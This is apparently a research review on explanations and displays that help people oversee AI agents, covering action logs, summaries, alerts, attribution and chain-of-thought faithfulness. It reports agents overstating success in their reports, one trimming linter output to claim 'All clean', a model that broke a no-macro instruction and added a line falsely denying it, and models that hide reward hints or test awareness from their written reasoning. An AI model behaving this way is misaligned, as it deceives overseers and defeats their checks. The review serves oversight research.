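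Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from Meta's Llama 3 raised accuracy by 24 points when the predictor was predicting Llama 3 itself, and by 18 points on average when it was predicting the other models. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from help with the task. Anyone who runs a simulation test can make the same check by including explanations from a different system. Only the extra gain from explanations by the system being predicted is good evidence that people have learned how that system behaves.

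The predictor in these experiments was a language model, GPT-5-mini. Using a model makes it practical to test thousands of predictions, but Hong and Roth leave open how closely the results match what people would do. A language model reads every word of a long explanation, while an engineer at the end of a shift may skip it. Language models are useful for discarding weak explanations with little effort, but the final test should be done with people like the eventual overseers.

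Even in tests with people, predicting an AI system's decisions is usually a substitute for the real task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), some participants predicted the AI's decisions from its explanations, and others made their own decisions with the AI's help. The results of the prediction task did not predict the results of the decision task, and people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they decided. One likely reason is that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it and accept the AI's answer.

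A test of the database agent should therefore include the engineers' actual decisions. The researcher can give engineers a set of plans, some of them harmful, to approve or refuse under the usual time pressure, and count the harmful plans they approve and the sound ones they refuse. The questions at each level help to explain these mistakes. If engineers approve a plan that would merge relatives' records, their answers can show whether they missed the matching rule, misunderstood it, or understood it but failed to foresee which customers it would affect.

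## Explanations that help an overseer notice what the AI did

An overseer can see everything a simple classifier did by reading one label, but an AI agent leaves far more to check. In the runs that *Atlas* (2026) describes, research agents worked for 84 minutes on average and left about 170 artifacts, including the papers they retrieved. Checking 2,000 actions at five seconds each would take an overseer almost three hours, possibly longer than doing the task by hand.

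Most of that reading would be of little use. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by agents that search the web. The agents took about 12 steps per task, and only a quarter of the steps helped to show how they had reached their answer. In the others, they loaded pages, scrolled, repeated failed attempts or followed searches that led nowhere. A useful display therefore has to show only some of the steps, which risks hiding one that matters.

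### How each display selects what to show

| Display | How it selects | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Records every action of the kinds its designers chose to capture | Whether an action had the intended effect; steps the agent should have taken but didn't |
| List of changes | Compares the files or records before and after the run | Data the agent read or sent elsewhere; changes it later reversed |
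| Summary | A person or an AI model picks out the main points | Anything the writer thought minor or didn't know |
| Highlighted steps | A person or an AI model marks the steps that support the result | Steps wrongly judged irrelevant; sources the agent never opened |
| Alerts | A rule or an AI model flags actions that look harmful | Harmful actions that look normal |
| Uncertainty marks | The system marks whatever it could not confirm | Mistakes about which it is confident |

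The main weakness of an **action log** is its length. One remedy is to reorganise the log without removing anything. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents the same run as a feed of actions, a timeline of how long each activity took, and a console with the commands. This makes a particular fact easier to find, but the overseer still has to think to look for it.

A complete log can also be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who had a web agent order a pizza and side dishes. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

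A **list of changes** avoids this problem because it compares the actual state before and after the agent acts. For software, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing the starting and ending versions of the code, inspecting the differences and running the tests, regardless of what the agent claims to have finished. For the agent that merges duplicate customer records, the list would give the old and new values of every record. But if the agent had also copied the records to an outside server, the list would not show it, because copying leaves the originals unchanged.

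The list could also run to thousands of merges. Software can group them by what the merged records had in common, so that 40 merges of people with different first names stand out from thousands of exact matches. The mother and daughter with matching details would be among those 40.

**Highlighting** further narrows what an overseer has to search. The HANSEL system uses a language model to pick out the web pages an agent relied on, then reopens them with the same searches and filters and marks the relevant passages in red. In tests it found 86% of the pages that human reviewers had selected. It chooses only among pages the agent visited, so if an agent claims to have found the cheapest flat in Detroit, HANSEL can't show the overseer a cheaper one on a page the agent never opened.

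Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested **uncertainty marks** in a checklist of the task's requirements. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it had not found enough information, and a red cross meant it had found a contradiction. A separate list gave the agent's assumptions, such as which visitors qualified for a discount. In an earlier version, one participant valued seeing what the agent could not find.

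The researchers prepared these marks by hand from the agent's own record. If the record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. An automatic version that relied on the same record would have the same flaw. A question mark is still a good reason to check a requirement, but ticks are not reliable enough to justify skipping the check.

### Summaries written by an AI system

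Summaries are quick to read, so overseers may be tempted to read nothing else. But the agent that did the work often writes the summary, and its account of its own actions can be false, so overseers also need records made independently of the agent.

The most common problem seems to be agents reporting more success than they achieved. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required them to read a set of files. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

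*AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with their recorded actions and found nine reports that the records contradicted. In all nine, the agent claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an overseer with little time should check claims of success first.

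Errors also occur in ordinary exchanges during the work. *Between the Commits* (2026) found that about 1 in 18 of the checkable facts that two coding agents stated was wrong. A response can contain several such statements, so the share of responses with at least one error was higher, at 22% to 23%.

A summary can also mislead by claiming slightly more than the evidence supports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code. The agent cut the output down to a line saying that the linter had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, then reported "All clean." The line showed that the check had finished, but not that the code was free of errors. If the report had included that line next to the claim, a reader could have noticed that it didn't support the claim.

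A second AI model could write the summary instead, but it needs the raw records, because it will repeat the first agent's mistakes if it works only from that agent's account. The 12 developers interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) similarly questioned the reliability of summaries written by agents and preferred displays based on observable actions.

The summary can come from more than one source. For the customer records, software can count the merges and deletions directly from the database, and a language model can describe them. If the description lists 300 deletions but the software's count is 412, the overseer has a reason to investigate.

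### How many errors people find without special aids

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people oversee a coding agent with ordinary tools. Thirty-six participants with at least basic knowledge of Python completed six short tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

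Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. One participant later explained that when the checks passed, they "assumed the solution was correct."

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participants did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or asking the agent to review its code. But only 35 cases produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those the participant did not recognise it.

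In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the mistake, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. An overseer is much more likely to notice this defect if the display lists the requirements that nobody has tested.

The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. This fits Gaube and colleagues' point that error detection depends on both how detectable the errors are and how able the overseer is. A single detection rate for "human oversight" would therefore mean little.

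### What changes when people get a better display

In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of AI agents judged whether an agent had completed an office task correctly. With only the chat interface, they were right in 7 of 23 sessions (30%). When they could also see a graph of the agent's steps and open each one, they were right in 15 of 23 (65%).

The graph helped most when the error was visible in its structure. In one task, a badly written prompt had swapped two groups of news articles, and the graph showed each group going to the wrong place. The share of participants who succeeded rose from one in six to five in six. In another, the agent had treated a fictional place on a CV as a location in Europe. The graph revealed little about this mistake, and the share who succeeded rose only from two in six to three in six.

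People who compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, compared with 1 of 10 for those who looked only at the final output. But participants chose how to check, so those who compared sources may simply have been better at the task. A more serious limitation is that every run contained an error, so the study can't show whether the graph also makes people reject good work.

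Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues got a much worse result from a flowchart. Twelve employees of a large technology company used three kinds of summary to judge a web agent's answers. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with the checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

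People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent looked up the ticket prices and added them, which is a sensible plan even if the agent took a price from the wrong row. Wu and colleagues' graph let people open each step, and some of the errors were in the plan itself. A diagram of the process therefore seems best suited to finding missing or misdirected steps, but the overseer needs the underlying data to find a mistake within a step.

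The researchers then linked the checklist to the full log and tested it on 12 new people. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, but participants who correctly rejected an answer took 230 seconds instead of 271. Participants who missed an error were more confident in their wrong judgement (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary log). This resembles the finding from simpler systems that mistakes can be harder to spot in a clearer model.

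Zhang and colleagues found much the same with highlighted web pages. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had to submit the correct answer for each. When the agent was wrong, they succeeded in 61% of cases with source links and a log, and in 68% with the highlighted pages as well. The difference is 2 cases out of 28 and could easily be chance. The highlighted pages did save time, with a correct answer taking 130 seconds on average instead of 168. But participants' confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7, far more than their accuracy justified.

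In two other experiments, people answered specific questions. Yan and colleagues had 20 people answer ten multiple-choice questions about coding agents' runs, including where an error had occurred and what had caused it. Zhao and colleagues had eight people look up facts about long runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced.

| Experiment | People | Task | Correct with ordinary display | Correct with new display |
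|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 20 | Judge a run that contained an error | 30% | 65% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | Replace a wrong answer with the right one | 61% | 68% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 12 | Judge answers, half of them wrong | 73% | 77% |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | Answer set questions about a run | 76% | 95% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Look up facts about a run | 80% | 93% |

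The percentages measure different things, so only the two figures within each row can be compared. In the last two rows, people also worked faster. Participants took 44 seconds per question instead of 100 in Yan and colleagues' study, and 90 instead of 145 in Zhao and colleagues'.

The last two results show that a good display helps people find a fact once they know which fact they want. But the question is a hint, as in SAGAT, so faster look-up is weak evidence that overseers will catch more errors.

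Evidence from real work is scarcer. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which a person worked with a lead agent and several subordinate agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' known errors. Another agent often caught an error first, so the person didn't necessarily overlook all the others.

### The arithmetic of alerts

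Alerts are attractive because they seem to solve the problem of not knowing where to look. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions, of which 4 are harmful. An automatic flag catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly marks 5% of the rest. On average, it produces:

- 4 × 0.90 = 3.6 real alerts
- 1,996 × 0.05 = 99.8 false alarms
- 3.6 + 99.8 = about 103 alerts in total

Only 3.6 of those 103 alerts, or about 3.5%, are for harmful actions, so the overseer has to dismiss about 28 false alarms for every harmful action they find. The flag is still useful because it reduces the overseer's reading by 95%, and a flagged action is about 17 times as likely to be harmful as one chosen at random.

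| Harmless actions wrongly marked | False alarms | All alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 14 | 26.5% |
| 5% | 100 | 103 | 3.5% |
| 10.6% | 212 | 215 | 1.7% |
| 16% | 319 | 323 | 1.1% |

If false alarms fall tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, the overseer gets about 14 alerts, and more than a quarter are real. Better detection would help much less. A flag that caught all four harmful actions but still marked 5% of harmless actions would raise about 104 alerts, of which 3.9% would be real. When harmful actions are this rare, the false-alarm rate almost entirely determines how many alerts the overseer has to review.

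The two highest rates in the table come from *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), which tested six AI models as code reviewers. The models wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict, 14% when it also asked for an explanation, and 16% under the fullest prompt. They accepted only about 1% of incorrect programs. These models judged whole programs, so a monitor judging an agent's individual actions could do better or worse.

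A run with few alerts may still have been unsafe. If the flag has a 90% chance of catching each harmful action, and these chances are independent, it will miss at least one action in about a third of runs with four harmful actions (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%).

Omissions can also be much harder to flag than other errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. An alert system could overlook a missing backup in the same way, because there is no action to flag. A list of required steps is a better safeguard against omissions.

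Pooling several systems catches more errors but also pools their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

### What false alarms do to attention

In the original example, an overseer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 96.5% of the time. Overseers therefore learn from each false alarm that checking is probably a waste of effort.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Every request uses some of the reviewer's attention and makes them a little more likely to approve without looking. The paper's results come from modelling, though, not from tests with human reviewers.

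Organisations that monitor computer networks for attacks have faced this problem for years. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that analysts spend considerable effort checking false alarms, and that alert fatigue affects their workload and the quality of their decisions. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, review 87 core studies of possible remedies. The main ones are filtering and ranking alerts, as control rooms do, combining alerts that belong to the same event, and using generative AI to support the analyst. Combining alerts would work well for AI agents, because one bad matching rule can set off hundreds of alerts that need only one decision.

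Because an overseer's attention is limited, a flag that catches fewer harmful actions can prevent more harm if it also raises fewer false alarms. Suppose an overseer with 103 alerts recognises only half of the harmful actions among them. The original flag catches 90% of the four harmful actions, so 4 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 1.8 are stopped. A stricter flag catches only 70% of harmful actions but marks just 0.5% of the others, so it raises about 13 alerts. If the overseer recognises 90% of the harmful actions among these, 4 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 2.5 are stopped. The overseer's recognition rates of 50% and 90% are invented, and an organisation would have to measure these rates for its own overseers before choosing a threshold.

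*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually weakens the attention, judgement and expertise that oversight needs. It also warns of a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on human approvals, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, the training will reward confident, oversimplified summaries.

This position paper draws on other research and presents the feedback loop as a possibility, without demonstrating it. The experiments on agent displays described above can't show whether it occurs either, since they tested people in short sessions rather than over months of work.

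Several of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals are useful even if the long-term decline turns out to be small. Software can check whatever needs no human judgement. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the overseer makes one considered decision instead of approving each step. An organisation can watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better displays are necessary, but argue that displays can't make up for long sessions or a lack of expertise, which call for breaks, rotation and training.

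They also suggest planting errors during everyday work, not only in tests. This measures the share of harmful actions that an overseer recognises, which is the unknown figure in the calculation above. It might also keep people alert, though perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

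Planted errors give overseers more to review, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use to judge performance. Some overseers will also approve the errors, so in the customer database example, a planted merge should appear in the review queue but have no connection to the live records.

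## Explanations that help an overseer understand why the AI did it

Suppose an engineer finds that an agent has merged a mother's customer record with her daughter's. The engineer knows what the agent did, but to choose the right repair, they also need to know whether a bad matching rule or a faulty record caused the merge.

### What a correct answer to "why" contains

As Miller argues, people who ask why usually have an alternative in mind, and the right answer depends on that alternative. Suppose the agent merges any two records that share a surname, an address and a phone number, and keeps the older record. An engineer who asks why it didn't leave a mother's and daughter's records separate needs to know that it never compares first names. That answer, though true, wouldn't help an engineer who asks why it kept the mother's record and deleted the daughter's. That engineer needs to know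 that it keeps the older record.

A correct explanation of why an AI did something names what made it do that rather than the alternative. An investigator can test a possible cause by changing only that and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how early versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. In one message, the word "vodka" seemed an obvious cause, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

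Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause when another would produce the same result. If the agent also merges records that share an email address, and the mother and daughter share one, then switching off either rule alone won't prevent the merge. An investigator who tested the rules separately would wrongly conclude that neither caused it.

The answer also has to be relevant to what the overseer is trying to do. Knowing that the training data caused the problem was useful to Anthropic's developers because they could correct the data. A company that only used the model could not do that, and would have needed to know which messages triggered the problem.

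*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how far it states the real causes of the behaviour, plausibility is whether it makes sense to the reader, and utility is whether it helps the reader achieve a goal. Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but they usually can't tell how faithful it is just by reading it.

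### Feature attribution: which parts of the input mattered

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. Sun describes several ways to calculate them. Perturbation methods delete or replace one part at a time and measure how much the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each part. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around a single case. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, average a part's contribution over all combinations of the other parts.

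LIME and SHAP, a popular Shapley method, only need to send inputs to the system and record the outputs, as Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*. An organisation can therefore use them on a model whose internals it cannot inspect.

Two sound methods can give different scores for the same decision. Suppose a simpler agent merges two records if the surnames match and either the address or the phone number also matches. For the mother and daughter, all three match. A perturbation method deletes each field in turn. Only deleting the surname changes the decision, so the address and phone number score zero. A Shapley method adds the three fields in every possible order and credits the one that triggers the merge, which is the surname in four of the six orders and the address and phone number in one each.

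| Field | Score from deleting it alone | Shapley score |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | 1 | 0.67 |
| Address | 0 | 0.17 |
| Phone number | 0 | 0.17 |
| First name | 0 | 0 |

Both columns are accurate, but an engineer who saw only the first could wrongly conclude that the surname alone is enough for a merge. The fields work together, and a separate score for each can't show this. Sun illustrates the same limitation with a fact-checking system, where the important feature was the name "Rodney" appearing in both the claim and the evidence. Newer methods therefore score pairs of words or passages.

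The first name is a bigger problem for the engineer. Its score of zero is correct because the agent ignores it, but ignoring it was the agent's mistake. A display of the most important fields would leave it out.

Attributions can also be unfaithful. With 20 input parts there are more than a million combinations, so Shapley methods usually estimate the scores from a sample of them. Deleting words can produce text unlike anything the system normally handles, so its response may be weak evidence about the original decision. The usual check is whether deleting the highest-scoring parts changes the output more than deleting random parts.

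### Contrastive explanations: why this and not that

A contrastive explanation shows why the AI produced one output rather than another. One method attributes the difference between the scores of two possible outputs, such as "merge" and "keep separate", so it leaves out whatever supports both equally. Another searches for the smallest change to the input that would have produced the alternative. For the mother and daughter, that change would be a different surname.

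This answer is true, but it doesn't help the engineer much. The engineer wants to know what is wrong with the rule, and an explanation that varies only the input doesn't identify that. It would also have to vary the rule and show that the agent would have kept the records apart if it had compared first names.

Some planning systems do something similar. When a user asks why the plan doesn't include a certain step, the system works out the best plan that does include it, then shows that this plan scores worse or can't work. The comparison is only as good as the scoring. If a delivery robot's software has no penalty for waking residents at night, its explanation for a 3 a.m. delivery can still be faithful, and it would show the overseer what to correct.

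The most likely failure is answering the wrong question, because the software has to infer which alternative the overseer had in mind, and there may be several equally small changes to choose from. Letting the overseer select the alternative avoids much of this guesswork.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this reasoning the same way it generates any other text, then generates the answer with the reasoning as part of its input. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer, but the model also does a lot of computation that never appears in the text. Plausible reasoning can be unfaithful because it omits a cause of the answer, or because the model would have reached the same answer without it.

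One way to test whether an explanation omits a cause is to introduce a cause deliberately. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) used six types of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes this study as the most comprehensive evaluation up to that point.

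If a model's reasoning mentions a hidden cause in only 25% of the answers that cause drives, not finding a bad reason is weak reassurance. Suppose the cause drives 10% of all the model's answers. Among the answers whose reasoning doesn't mention it, it still drives 7.7% (0.075 ÷ 0.975), so reading the reasoning has lowered the risk by less than a quarter. But an overseer who does find the bad cause in the text has learned something important.

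Both of those models are old now, but newer ones can also omit a cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while a line in its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line, it always gave an odd one. Small changes to the prompt altered this behaviour, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the model's public interface.

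Another test measures whether each step of the reasoning affects the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models this way. A step is necessary if removing it changes the model's answer, and sufficient if the model can recover the answer from that step alone. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training by reward), 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, and at most 2% were sufficient. On the sixth task, a set of medical questions, only 24% were necessary.

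The study describes the reasoning of the general-purpose models as decorative. That may be too strong, because a model could have relied on two steps that each support the answer on their own, so that removing either one changes nothing. A high score shows that the model uses the steps it writes, but the model can still omit the hint that led it to reason that way.

The trend is discouraging. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could degrade as the systems develop.

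### Asking the model afterwards

An overseer can also ask the model why it did something. The model then reads the record of the conversation and writes a likely explanation, which may not draw on what happened inside the model when it acted.

For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had carried the one, as taught in schools. This was plausible and would produce the right total, but it was not the method the model had used.

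Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for caution when a researcher asks a model whether it thought it was taking a test. The model can use the whole conversation to work out an answer it had not reached when it acted, or it might answer dishonestly.

In one training episode, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (stored shortcuts for a series of commands). It used one anyway and, without being asked, added a line of code stating that it had not. An AI agent's explanation to its reviewer deserves as much suspicion as its report that a job is finished.

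The remedy is again to change the supposed cause. If an agent's explanation for merging two records is that the phone numbers matched, the engineer can change one number in a copy of the database and run the agent again. This test should be routine for important decisions, and software can do most of it. It is harder when the agent took hundreds of steps or dealt with people outside the company, because nobody can repeat the run under the same conditions.

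### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers with access to a model's internals don't have to rely on what the model writes for its users. As a model processes text, it produces an activation, a long list of numbers, at each layer and each position in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool called the natural language autoencoder that describes an activation in ordinary language.

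The tool consists of two modified copies of the model. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards both for a close match, on the theory that a description can't support a good reconstruction unless it contains much of the information in the activation. The researchers measure the match as follows:

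**share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)**

Their tools scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions still miss a good part of the activation. This score does not directly reward truth or even readability. The descriptions stay readable mainly because both copies were first trained on summaries written by another Claude model, which had to guess what a model reading the text would be "thinking about". Some of that guesswork may remain in the finished tool.

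The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often right when they described broad themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The researchers could check claims about the text the model was reading, but they had no direct way to check claims about its reasoning, which an overseer needs in order to understand why the model did something. The copy that writes the descriptions is a capable language model, so it might infer a reason that was never in the activation.

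The researchers therefore tested some claims by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". They also edited descriptions in the odd-number experiment so that even numbers brought a penalty. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to its activations. These results are good evidence that the descriptions captured real causes in both cases, but the couplet edit failed about half the time, so much of the model's choice of rhyme remains unexplained.

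The tool has also found things that written reasoning did not reveal. The researchers used its descriptions from 50 positions in each transcript to check whether Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test. The descriptions referred to a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. The descriptions referred to tests less often after the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as one would expect if the measure works.

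The tool also raised false alarms on two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. In an evaluation where the model could blackmail an engineer, the tool found fewer references to a test than the model's own writing contained, apparently because it sampled only 50 positions in a long response.

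Another case shows how easily someone could misread these descriptions. Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. It reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, which sounds alarming, but only where the model gave its answer and not before. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect the output, indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and gave its own result more weight than the tool's.

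Another technique, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used it to find reasoning that was absent from the model's output. They describe these concepts as a small set on top of much more automatic processing, so a cause of the model's behavior could be missing from the list. The readings can also be wrong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text added a lot of noise to the original calculation, and developed a version that discards the worst readings and filters out spurious words.

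In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted its main focus from fully explaining how models work to safety work likely to be useful within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

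This judgement fits the evidence. The tools are good at suggesting causes that nobody had thought of, which investigators can then test by other means. They also take a lot of compute. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens (pieces of words) for each activation, and running it on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so a monitor would miss most of a long agent run.

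### Whether reasons improve decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not help anyone oversee the system. Before 2025, researchers mostly studied this with classifiers that gave a recommendation and a short explanation, and the results were disappointing. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people performed better with an explained recommendation than with no AI, but found no benefit from adding the explanation to the recommendation.

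*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they don't cover today's agents.

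One reason for the poor results is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output or action when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong.

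An invented example shows how this can look like an improvement. An agent makes 1,000 proposals, 900 sound and 100 harmful, and an engineer approves or rejects each one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 810 of 900 | 873 of 900 |
| Harmful proposals rejected | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 86% | 90.3% |

The explanations raise the engineer's accuracy by more than four percentage points, but the engineer lets through 70 harmful proposals instead of 50. Someone who approved everything would be right 90% of the time, so harmful proposals approved and harmless proposals rejected need to be counted separately.

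Language models write more fluent explanations than those older systems, which can make overreliance worse. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people to check factual claims. People who read a model's explanations were faster than people who used a search engine and about as accurate, but they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Giving people arguments for and against each claim reduced the overreliance, but they did not do significantly better than people with a search engine.

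Another approach is to make people think before they see the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that, for example, asked people to make their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. An organisation that chose its oversight tools by user satisfaction would therefore tend to pick the less effective ones.

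### The argument that explanations help when people can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple theory of these results. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI system's answer, so knowing how the system reached the answer is not enough.

Suppose an AI system picks one exit of a maze as the correct one. A line drawn from the start to that exit lets a person check the answer by looking for walls across it. Feature attribution rarely lets a person check an answer. A doctor may learn that a patient's age contributed most to a predicted risk of readmission, but that doesn't show whether the patient will return. Fok and Weld think that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any explanation, which would limit what better explanation methods could achieve.

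They also distinguish two ways to judge whether someone relied on a system appropriately: by the outcome, where accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake, or by the strategy, where accepting an answer is reasonable if the system can be expected to do better than the person. Suppose an agent merges records correctly 97% of the time and an unaided engineer 90% of the time. Accepting every merge is a sensible strategy for accuracy, but the engineer would then catch no errors and serve no purpose as an overseer.

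Experiments with mazes partly support the theory. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze, but they made little difference when the maze was easy. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance, so whether people check depends on effort and reward as well as on whether checking is possible.

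Recent experiments with AI agents suggest that making answers easier to check helps only modestly. In small studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people could check a web agent's answers against highlighted passages or a linked log, but many still missed the errors.

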